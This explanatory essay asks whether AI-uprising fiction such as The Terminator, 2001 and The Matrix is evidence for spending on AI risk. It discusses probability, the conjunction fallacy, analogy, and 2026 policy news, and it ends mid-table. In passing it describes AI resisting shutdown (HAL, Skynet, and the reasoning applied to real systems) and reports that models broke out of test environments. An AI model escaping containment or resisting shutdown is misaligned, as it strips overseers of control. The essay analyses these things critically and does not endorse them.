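# Fictional scenarios as grounds for spending on AI risk

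## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A fictional scenario is a sequence of events, including the outcome, that an author invents for a story. Scenarios in which a machine or an artificial creature turns on people are old and popular, and they often come up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people cite them when asking governments and companies to spend money on AI risk, and others cite them as a reason not to spend it. Both sides usually use the film *The Terminator* as their example. AI risk includes accidents, misuse and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

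With its steps written out, the argument for spending runs as follows:

1. In *The Terminator*, machines turn on humanity.
2. What the machines do in the film, real machines may well do.
3. If real machines may well turn on humanity, people should pay to prepare.
4. Therefore, people should pay to prepare.

The argument against spending starts from the same film:

1. The idea that machines will turn on humanity comes from *The Terminator*.
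2. A danger that people got from a film is not a real danger.
3. People should not pay to prepare for a danger that is not real.
4. Therefore, people should not pay to prepare.

Speakers normally leave out line 2, though both arguments depend mainly on it. Each conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who disputes the reasoning has to dispute a premise. A person can reject both versions of line 2 on the ground that a screenplay is no guide to whether real machines are dangerous or safe. Whether it is a guide depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the film would be if the danger were real than if it were not. Rejecting both arguments does not settle whether to spend the money, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

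Hardly anyone states either argument so plainly. In 2023 the cryptographer Matthew Green complained that part of the "AI safety" community consisted of "people who saw Terminator too many times", and left his readers to draw the conclusion. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, replied that history offers very few cases of a new technology threatening to end the world, so experts and the public both turn to invented ones. He pointed out that the investor Ian Hogarth had mentioned *Jurassic Park* in an essay warning about the race to build more capable AI. Hale (2026) used a line that sounds like the first argument, *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, as the title of a report on American lawmakers who wanted AI rules before the midterm elections. Its force comes from the fact that the people who build the systems are raising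 the alarm, which would be worth knowing even if *Frankenstein* had never been written.

### The stories

In Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a student named Victor Frankenstein assembles a creature from parts of corpses, brings it to life and abandons it in disgust. The creature is gentle at first, but people who see it drive it away, and it takes revenge on Victor by killing those close to him. It kills more of them after he breaks a promise to make it a companion.

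In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to work, and the two astronauts on duty plan to disconnect the computer. HAL kills one of them and three crew members in hibernation before the survivor shuts it down. HAL's stated reason is that the crew would endanger the mission.

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), the United States military hands control of its defenses to a computer network called Skynet. Skynet comes to see all people as a threat, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots. It sends one of the robots, a Terminator, back in time to kill the mother of the man who will lead the human resistance. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet attacked when its operators, alarmed that it had become self-aware, tried to switch it off.

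In *The Matrix* (1999), by Lana and Lilly Wachowski, machines have already won a war against humans. During the war, people darkened the sky to cut the machines off from solar power. The machines now keep people in pods and draw energy from their bodies while a simulated world occupies their minds.

Only *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* fit the premise that machines turn on humanity. HAL kills four people, and Frankenstein's creature has a grievance against one man. HAL and Skynet act against people who are about to switch them off, which is close to what AI researchers call misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. Frankenstein's creature turns on his maker because he was neglected. Someone who compares AI to Frankenstein may therefore have a different failure in mind, with a different remedy, from someone who compares it to Skynet.

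### September 2026

The dispute reached the top of American politics in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both firms were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to keep AI systems to the aims people intend), publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models low but worried about later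 systems that might improve themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slower pace. On September 14, President Trump dismissed the recent concerns as a "hoax" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*, 2026). On September 16, Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reported Vice President JD Vance's comments on the All-In podcast. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, adding that if it was too late for that, the companies should build defenses. On September 29, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Vance said that many Americans hear "AI" and think of Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*, but "that's just not gonna happen" (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026).

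In his Frankenstein remark, Vance objected to the companies asking for regulation while they went on making something that he granted, at least for the sake of the point, might be dangerous. That is not the argument against spending. His Skynet remark comes closer, because he traced the public's fear to a film and then denied the danger, though he did not give the fear's origin as a reason for the denial. In the same appearance he described AI-assisted hacking as a real and present problem. Coxon and Hubinger based their case on the speed of the technology, the competition between companies and the lack of a plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Refuting the argument from *The Terminator* therefore does not address their case.

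### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a different kind of number from those an insurer works with, though it looks similar. Distinctions drawn by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explain why. He was writing in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, which at the time attracted predictions as extreme as those about AI.

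In a decision under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. For example, a European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, so a bet on one number wins with probability 1/37. The bet pays 35 to 1, so a gambler loses on average 1/37 of the stake, about 2.7%. In a decision under *uncertainty*, people do not know the probabilities, or do not know them precisely enough. An example is a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn of red and black balls when nobody will tell the gambler the mix. The gambler still knows that the ball will be red or black, and what each result pays.

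Under *great uncertainty*, people lack more than probabilities. They may not know what options they have, what consequences could follow, whether they can rely on the experts, or how to value the outcomes. Hansson held that technologies nobody has yet built mostly fall into this category, and his reasons also apply to other fields. Nobody knows whether such a technology is feasible. It also has no design yet, so people describe it by what it would do. An engineer can estimate how often a reactor will fail by examining its pumps and valves, but a self-replicating nanorobot described only by its function has no parts to examine. The same is true of Skynet, because its writers had to show what it does but not how it works. Much also depends on how people would respond to the technology through markets, politics and custom, and experience with earlier inventions may be a poor guide to that response.

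The hoped-for benefits are uncertain too. Hansson observed that enthusiasts for nanotechnology saw how uncertain the predicted disasters were and critics saw how uncertain the predicted cures were, but both groups played down the uncertainty in their own predictions.

AI in 2026 falls into more than one category. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Investigators can examine and count such incidents, and with enough cases they may be able to calculate usable frequencies. No one can do that for extinction caused by a future system that improves itself. Such extinction is a speculative technological risk, meaning a possible harm from a technology, or from a use of it, that does not yet exist or has no record of failures from which to compute a frequency. "Risk" in that phrase, as in "AI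 risk" and "existential risk", has its loose everyday meaning. In Hansson's vocabulary, these are cases of great uncertainty.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called the 10% a personal estimate, which is neither a company forecast nor a measurement. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside the laboratories can use a figure like this as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Other well-known figures are hard to compare with it because they concern different events. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, while Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cited a 2022 poll of machine-learning researchers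 in which the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe from AI, and 10% when the question specified a loss of human control. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more probable, and the wording of the questions probably influenced the answers.

The estimates still have some value, because people often have to act on a considered guess. But even with a reliable estimate of 10%, a funder would need to know which measures could lower that probability, and by how much.

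### What preparation can mean

The first argument concludes that we should "pay to prepare", which could mean hiring a few researchers or giving up a technology. The main kinds of preparation differ in how much they require us to spend or give up, and in what a supporter has to show to justify them.

| Kind of preparation | Example from 2026 | Main cost | What a supporter needs to show |
|---|---|---|---|
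| Research | Work on keeping superintelligent systems under human control | Salaries and computing time | That the problem is open and the work could narrow it |
| Monitoring | Extra monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's break-outs | Staff, computing time, some delay | That trouble would leave signs early enough for someone to act |
| Audits | Independent checks on AI companies' safety measures | Fees, and outsiders' access to company secrets | That outsiders can find what a company misses or hides |
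| Emergency plans | Tools for slowing automated AI development on purpose | Planning and drills, with larger costs only on use | That a crisis is plausible and that improvising would make it worse |
| Restrictions | A permanent ban on superintelligence | The benefits of whatever nobody gets to build | That the harm avoided outweighs those benefits, and that the ban would hold |

Each example had influential backers. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for the slowing tools in a July letter. Executives at the September 29 meeting agreed to voluntary standards that included independent audits, according to Slashdot's *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (2026). Six days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had presented a bill containing the ban. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the bill would also create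 a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Research is the easiest spending to justify under great uncertainty, because it is meant to reduce that uncertainty and a government that funds it for three years can stop in the fourth. Monitoring can be useful even if the catastrophe never comes. A system that catches an AI model breaking into a company's servers may also catch a human hacker, so supporters can justify much of the spending without mentioning extinction. A permanent ban on superintelligence has neither advantage. It would also deny people whatever superintelligence might have done for medicine or energy, and those gains are as uncertain as the catastrophe. This loss is an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of money or attention that people give up, and it does not appear in a budget.

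The emergency tools and the ban are easy to confuse because both concern slowing AI development, but building the tools doesn't commit anyone to using them. A legislator could reasonably vote for the tools on evidence far too weak to justify the ban, and a skeptic who refutes the case for the ban has not thereby refuted the case for the tools. Vance, for example, opposed a "massive new regulatory regime" but wanted better cyber defenses and wanted companies to answer for their products under existing liability law. Both sides have to say which measure they are arguing about before anyone can settle who has the burden of proof, meaning the duty to give reasons or else lose the argument.

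## Whether a film can be evidence about a real danger

A film, like any other observation, is evidence for a claim if its likelihood ratio is above 1, meaning that we would be more likely to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. If a smoke alarm sounds on 95% of nights with a fire and on 1% of nights without one, the ratio is 95, so hearing it is strong evidence of a fire. An alarm that sounded every night would have a ratio of 1, so hearing it would not be evidence of a fire.

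Suppose a person starts out thinking there is a 2% chance that machines will one day turn on humanity. Suppose also that Hollywood had a 90% chance of making a film like *The Terminator* whether or not the danger is real, because audiences enjoy killer robots. These numbers are only illustrations. In 1,000 worlds that fit what this person knows, the danger is real in 20, and 18 of those have the film. The danger is not real in the other 980, and 882 of those have the film. The danger is therefore real in 18 of the 900 worlds that have the film, so the chance is still 2% once the person takes the film into account.

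If Hollywood had only an 80% chance of making the film in a safe world, 784 of the 980 safe worlds would have it. The danger would then be real in 18 worlds out of 802, or about 2.2%:

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8) ≈ 0.022

The likelihood ratio here is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The odds after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49, so the film would need a ratio of 49 to make the danger as likely as not. If nobody had made the film, the chance of danger would be 2 in 198, or about 1%. If a person would have been no less worried had James Cameron never made *The Terminator*, they are not using it as evidence.

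The ratio can differ much from 1 only if facts about the danger reach the screenwriter. A novelist who fought in a war can put what she saw into a novel, and readers can learn about the war from it. In 1984, Cameron could not observe the AI systems of 2026 or later. He could have known what computer scientists of his day feared, and if they had good reasons, the film is faintly connected to those reasons. But a funder can ask for the reasons directly, and the film adds no further evidence once she has them. Stories about creations that turn on their makers are also older than computers, as *Frankenstein* shows, so their popularity cannot depend on anything people have learned about computers.

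Adding more films does not help much. Ten independent films, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would have a combined ratio of about 3.2 and raise a 2% probability to about 6%. But films are not independent, because writers watch each other's work and studios copy recent hits.

### Yudkowsky's objections to fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for many years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but in a 2007 essay he complained about how people responded when he brought up the subject. More than half the time, they named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He called the mistake generalizing from fictional evidence, which means treating events in a story as observed cases and inferring from them what will happen.

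Part of Yudkowsky's complaint is that an author cannot write "I don't know". A forecaster can give the stock market a 60% chance of rising and a 40% chance of falling, but a novelist has to pick one outcome. He illustrated this with a parody whose hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. One reader found a good exception in Mark Twain's "A Medieval Romance", which ends with Twain admitting that he could not see how to get his heroine out of trouble and was giving up.

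Other readers raised more serious objections in the comments. One pointed out that a story is also someone's simulation of what might happen. *The Terminator* drew on long-standing ideas about AI, and an analyst's scenario is invented too. Another remarked that Yudkowsky's own posts rarely contain probability distributions. Both are right that a lack of numbers does not distinguish fiction from analysis. But an analyst can go back and add a branch she left out, while a film can't include every branch and still be watchable.

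A single path through the future can also be informative if it comes from a good sample. A commenter mentioned programs that play the board game Go by finishing a position many times with random moves and counting the wins. This works because the program controls how it samples the games. The same commenter doubted that science fiction novels sample the future well, and the way publishers and studios choose stories is good reason to share that doubt.

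Yudkowsky also argued that a detailed plot needs a great deal of evidence before it is worth considering. He measured evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. He called the idea that AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a 100-bit proposition, which means that it starts with a chance of about one in 10^30. Anyone who treats it as a live question is acting as if they already had about 98 bits of evidence, enough to bring the odds to roughly 1 to 4. A handful more bits would make it nearly certain. Almost all of the evidence is therefore needed to narrow the countless things that might happen to a short list, and a person who starts from a film has not gathered that evidence.

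The figure of 100 bits is rhetorical, since nobody has measured the plot of *The Matrix* in bits. It also applies only to someone who means the whole plot. Most people who mention the film probably mean something like "machines might overpower us", which has far fewer details and so needs far less evidence. One commenter defended such references as lossy compression, which shrinks a file, such as a photograph, by discarding detail. Naming a film takes seconds, while explaining the idea may take an hour. But the listener has to guess which details the speaker meant, and may include unintended ones, such as the pods that hold humans in the film.

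A film can distort a debate by setting its starting point. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* will picture robot armies and a long war, and ask who would win. Yudkowsky wanted people to ask how many different kinds of mind an engineer could build, and how much the outcome depends on how the first ones are set up. Journalists used to ask him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy, as though it had to be one of them.

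This is not a reason to avoid science fiction. One contributor to the discussion argued that people who never read it tend to imagine the future as the present with jetpacks added, because they have not read about a hundred other futures. That seems plausible, and it suggests that the problem is knowing only one story. Another commenter had collected stories about technologies that enhance intelligence and was surprised by how few useful ideas they contained about the effects. Reading widely probably reduces the influence of any single film, but it cannot introduce readers to futures that no publisher would buy.

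Yudkowsky argues that people can treat a story as evidence even when they know it is fiction. Moviegoers do not think *The Terminator* is a prophecy, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. Yet when someone proposes building a very intelligent machine, they may object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened in another country. Yudkowsky caught himself reasoning this way when somebody cited a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as evidence that connecting brains to computers would not add much to intelligence. He protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending the abilities of a fictional man, whom Vinge could have given any abilities that suited the plot.

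Yudkowsky supported this claim with anecdotes. As a commenter complained, he did not estimate how often people make the mistake or how much it harms them. Experiments on how stories persuade people are better evidence on those questions. His logical point holds however rare the mistake is, because anyone who counts Skynet's war as a past case is counting something that never happened.

### Good-story bias

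Studios choose plots that people will pay to watch. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the distortion that may follow "good-story bias". He argued that if people's sense of which futures are realistic comes from films, television and novels, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because those feel familiar. He asked his readers when they had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such an extinction may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes beat an army of robots, but it would not make a very entertaining film.

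John Cramer, a physicist who also writes science fiction, listed some of the pressures on authors in Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990), a newsletter about nanotechnology. A technology that is too powerful ruins the suspense. The future has to look enough like the present for readers to find their way around. A novel follows a few people, while a real technological revolution involves thousands. And characters cannot be much more intelligent than the person writing them. This last limit is serious for stories about superintelligence, because Skynet can use only strategies that a screenwriter could think of. Cramer noticed that Vinge avoided the problem in *Marooned in Realtime*. The characters are in suspended animation when runaway technological growth reaches its climax and the rest of humanity vanishes, so Vinge never has to describe what happened.

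In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, the economist Robin Hanson found that even science fiction writers who are careful with their physics combine it with economic assumptions he considered laughable. The writers seldom claim to be forecasters. Westfahl (2009) reports in *Pitfalls of Prophecy* that they keep explaining that they are exploring possible futures for entertainment or food for thought.

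An invented example shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose that sudden extinction was four times as probable as a robot war, and that writers thought up plots in those proportions. If studios were 100 times as likely to film a robot war plot, they would make 25 films about robot wars for every film about sudden extinction. Anyone who judged the two dangers by how often they appear on screen would wrongly conclude that a robot war was more probable, even though the writers' plots had matched the real chances.

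The bias can therefore lead people to overlook real dangers as well as to imagine false ones. Bostrom advised raising one's estimate of boring hypotheses and lowering one's estimate of dramatic ones. He thought this would shift probability toward the existential risks that are hardest to turn into a story, and that it might raise the total probability of existential risk. The second suggestion is less certain, because a future in which AI causes no catastrophe also makes a poor film, so the same advice should raise the estimate of that future too. Bostrom did not measure the bias, and he described the psychology of risk as a "rather messy field". A skeptic can fairly use his argument to doubt Skynet's war, with its brave resistance and narrow escapes, but not to doubt a catastrophe that would be over within hours.

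### Why added details make a story more convincing

A plot is a series of events, and by the conjunction rule of probability theory, two events together can never be more probable than either one alone: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Suppose each step in a plot much like that of *The Terminator* has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened. The figure after each step is the chance that the story gets that far.

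1. A government puts a computer network in charge of its weapons (50%).
2. The network comes to treat people as a threat (25%).
3. Its operators try to switch it off and fail (12.5%).
4. The network starts a nuclear war (6.25%).
5. It builds robots to hunt the survivors (about 3%).

None of the five steps looks far-fetched at 50%, but the whole story has about a 3% chance. That result depends heavily on the 50%, since at 90% a step the chance would be 59%.

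The 3% figure is the chance of this particular plot, so it doesn't cover the whole risk from AI. Leaving out the robots doubles the chance, and a nuclear war without robots would still be a disaster. Other disasters might not involve weapons networks. If ten plots exclude one another and each has a 3% chance, the chance that one of them happens is 30%. The rule therefore counts against any particular story, but estimating the danger of AI requires considering all the ways things could go wrong, including those nobody has written down.

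People often break this elementary rule. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to a habit of judging probability by resemblance, which they called the representativeness heuristic. Linda sounds like a feminist, so adding feminism makes the description fit her better.

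Training helped only sometimes. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a version that asked for ratings. In another study, internists read about a patient with a blood clot in the lungs and ranked symptoms by probability. Over five problems of this type, an average of 91% ranked a typical symptom combined with a very unusual one, such as "shortness of breath and partial paralysis," as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

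The experiments most relevant to films were about forecasts. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events that might happen in 1983. In July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some people judged an outcome alone, and others judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. The estimates below are geometric means, a kind of average that limits the influence of a few very high answers.

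| Who answered | Outcome alone | Estimate | Outcome with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend all diplomatic relations | 0.47% |
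| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

The forecasters who read about an invasion of Poland gave an estimate more than three times as high as their colleagues did, even though the event they were judging had to be less probable. Tversky and Kahneman observed that the representativeness heuristic "generally favors outcomes that make good stories". If so, the stories that studios are more likely to film are also the ones that audiences are more likely to find probable.

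No individual forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version of a question. Those who read about Poland may also have learned something useful. Perhaps the others had not thought of an invasion, in which case 0.14% was too low and the people who gave 0.47% had good reason to go higher. A film can help in the same way. Someone who has never wondered whether a machine might resist its operators could reasonably think again after watching *2001*. The overlooked possibility justifies a higher estimate, though the viewer still has to check it against what engineers know. Details of the film such as HAL's calm voice and the spaceship should not raise the estimate further.

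In *Burdensome Details*, another essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the forecasters should have been alarmed by the word "and" and cut their estimate by a factor of at least four. He also recommended thinking about why the two countries might break off relations, which would have helped the group that never read about Poland.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could help planners by stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. One reason was that scenarios make a chain of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, seem more probable than an outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan that fails. This should worry people who are relaxed about AI, because a company's plan for keeping an AI system under control is a chain of likely steps, and a story in which it works may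 seem more probable than it is.

### The dispute over the experiments

Some psychologists think the participants reasoned well and the experimenters misunderstood them. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, pointed out that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible", and that one dictionary illustrates "likely" with the phrase "a credible story". People also expect what they are told to be relevant. If the question were purely mathematical, the description of Linda would be useless, since the answer follows from the word "and". A sensible listener might therefore conclude that the experimenter wants to know which statement fits Linda best.

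To check, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them broke the rule. They then asked the students to explain "probability", as used in the problem, to someone who did not know the word. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. Of the 15 students who had broken the rule, 12 gave no mathematical explanation. The sample is small, and people may not describe their own reasoning accurately afterwards, but one would expect this result if many of the students were answering a different question.

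This cannot account for all of the 1983 results. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman avoided the word "probability" and offered money. They asked students to bet on which sequence would appear in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One choice was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The shorter sequence is the better bet, because it appears whenever the longer one does. Yet 65% of the 125 students who could actually win $25 chose the longer one, whose share of greens is closer to the die's. The forecasters in Istanbul gave their answers as percentages, so they were less likely to read "probability" as something like "a credible story".

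The wording of a question still matters a great deal. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of them gave a higher figure for the second question. When other students had to say how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this error. Hertwig argued that the remaining errors in questions about numbers came largely from the word "and". "Bank tellers and feminists" can mean people who are both, or all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, as in "we invited friends and colleagues".

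Hertwig and Kahneman tested this idea together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda belonged to a given group. Each person judged only one of the key groups, and the experiments differed in how many unrelated groups, such as high school teachers, people also judged. Hertwig predicted that the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test online with 1,032 people. The table gives the average estimates for Linda.

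| Study | Unrelated groups on the list | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 1 | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 2 | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 3 | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 0 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

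Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments and Hertwig's in the second. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error. Kahneman, who had not expected the second result, accepted that people sometimes resist judging by resemblance. The replication favors Kahneman on the wording, because the clearer phrase made no difference even with no other groups on the list. But Chandrashekar and colleagues also tested a second character, a bohemian named James, and found no error. People guessed that about 18 of 100 men like him were Republicans and that about 15 were Republicans and artists. So the error is real but depends on the case, and its size in one experiment is a poor guide to how much a film would mislead anyone.

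The dispute has some bearing on budgets. Hertwig and Gigerenzer quote a 1989 argument by Nancy Kanwisher that errors of this kind had distorted American security policy, because planners overemphasized the most extreme scenarios and neglected less flashy but more likely ones. Hertwig and Gigerenzer doubted that the Linda experiments justified such alarm. Even if they are right, and a voter who tells a pollster that a war with Skynet is "probable" may without error mean only that the story is coherent, a legislator would be wrong to read the answer as an estimate of the danger and set a budget by it.

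## What an analogy with an invented case can and cannot show

Someone who brings up *The Terminator* may not be offering it as evidence. They may mean that AI resembles Skynet in some ways and so probably resembles it in another. That is an analogical argument, an inference that because two cases are alike in known respects, they are alike in a further one. The philosopher Paul Bartha sets out its form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013):

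1. The source case is like the target case in certain known respects.
2. The source case has a further feature.
3. Therefore, the target case also has that feature, or one like it.

In an analogy, the source is the case the speaker claims to know about, and the target is the one in doubt. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that living creatures inhabit them too. An argument of this form can have true premises and a false conclusion, so its strength depends on how well the premises support the conclusion.

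Counting similarities does not measure that support. Bartha borrows an example from Peter Achinstein, who noticed that "has the same color as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of lines. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that lines of the same length do. Skynet and a real AI system both run on computers and cost a lot of money, but neither similarity bears on whether the real system will attack anybody.

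In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for a good analogical argument in science. The two cases must share observable properties. In the source case, those properties must be causally connected to the further property that the speaker wants to infer in the target case. And no one can have shown that the target lacks something essential to that connection. Bartha finds these requirements too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its color, its crooked path and its smell of sulfur. Pointed metal attracts the fluid, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too. The argument was good even though Franklin knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal.

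Bartha's own theory sets two conditions for an argument from analogy. The source case must have a clear connection between the shared features and the inferred one, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case. A difference between the cases weakens the argument only if the connection depends on it.

He also notes that people who call a conclusion plausible may mean that it has a fair probability, or only that it deserves investigation. Franklin meant the second when he ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." An analogy that shows only that a conclusion deserves investigation can justify funding research, but not imposing a ban.

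### Observed cases and invented cases

Whether the source case in an analogy has to be real depends on the conclusion being drawn. In *Analogies and Missing Premises*, Trudy Govier (1989) distinguished inductive analogies, which are used to predict, from a priori analogies, which are used to decide how to describe or treat something.

An inductive analogy needs a real source case whose features people have observed. Govier's example is the argument that citizens can abolish war because citizens abolished slavery. This argument works only if citizens' movements really did play a large part in abolishing slavery, and if war resembles slavery in the ways that affect what such movements can achieve. If those movements had failed, that would count against the claim that citizens can abolish war.

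The source case in an a priori analogy can be "positively fanciful", in Govier's words. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a violinist who can survive only while connected to another person's body. She argued that this person would have no duty to stay connected, and that a pregnant woman likewise has no duty to sustain a fetus, even if the fetus is a person. The argument doesn't require that anyone has ever been in the violinist's position, because it relies on the principle that people should treat relevantly similar cases alike. A critic has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or reject the verdict about the violinist.

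"Skynet attacked its makers, so advanced AI will attack its makers" is a prediction based on an invented case. Bartha's first condition requires a clear connection between Skynet's intelligence and its attack, but the only connection is that the screenwriters put both in the script. They could have had Skynet negotiate instead. In the 1991 sequel, they made a reprogrammed Terminator protect a boy, so someone could argue just as well that advanced AI will protect children.

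An a priori analogy can put the same film to better use:

1. If you were about to put Skynet in charge of a country's missiles, you would want an off switch that it could not defeat.
2. You would want the switch because Skynet could act without waiting for orders, could do enormous harm and might pursue aims that you did not intend.
3. This real AI system has those three features.
4. Therefore, you should want such a switch for this system.

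The first two lines can be reasonable even if Skynet does not exist. The third line is a claim about the world, and the film provides no evidence about it. A skeptic can accept the first two lines and reply that the system in question could not do much harm, or that a switch would give hackers a way to shut down something that hospitals depend on. The argument can be used to ask the skeptic where the two cases differ, but not to estimate the probability of disaster.

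Thinking about the story can also make the demand for an off switch more exact. In the sequel, Skynet's operators try to pull the plug and Skynet fights back, so an ordinary switch would not be enough for a machine like Skynet. Experiments would have to show whether any real system would behave that way.

*Arguments by Analogy and What We Can Learn about Them from Aristotle* (2014) reports that the philosophers Govier, Waller and Guarini all accept the distinction between arguments from observed cases and arguments from invented ones. They disagree about whether an argument from an invented case is really a deduction from an unstated rule. Here the rule might be "Nobody should run a dangerous machine that they cannot stop." Govier resists adding such rules, partly because they are often more doubtful than the conclusion and partly because they make the invented case unnecessary. But people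 already apply this rule to trains and factory machinery, which makes it less doubtful than most, so a speaker who can state it might as well leave out Skynet.

Even a sound a priori analogy leaves most practical questions open. In *Speculating about technology in ethics*, Hannah Maslen (2015) described an imaginary pill that removes fatigue and is completely safe. Asking whether a surgeon must take it can teach us something about professional duties, but it doesn't settle what a medical college should advise about modafinil, a real drug that has side effects and affects people differently. Similarly, a legislator who decides that AI systems need off switches still has to learn from engineers which designs work and what they cost.

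### The dispute over *The Terminator*

In March 2021, on the podcast *The Weeds*, Matt Yglesias asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the threat in the *Terminator* films was "for real". Piper answered that AI risk did not look much like *The Terminator*. She thought the field had suffered from stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns, because listeners found those stories ridiculous.

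The pseudonymous writer skluug objected in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, "AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not". skluug reduced the case for concern to two claims: people may create AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. skluug argued that these claims explain both why Skynet is a believable villain and why real AI is dangerous. Yglesias agreed in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published on Slow Boring in April 2022, but he called the film an introduction to the problem, not a substitute for a serious treatment.

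The table compares the films with arguments about misalignment.

| Feature | In the films | In arguments about real AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | Skynet attacks when its operators try to pull the plug | A system that people switch off cannot achieve its goal, so it has a reason to stop them | Closely |
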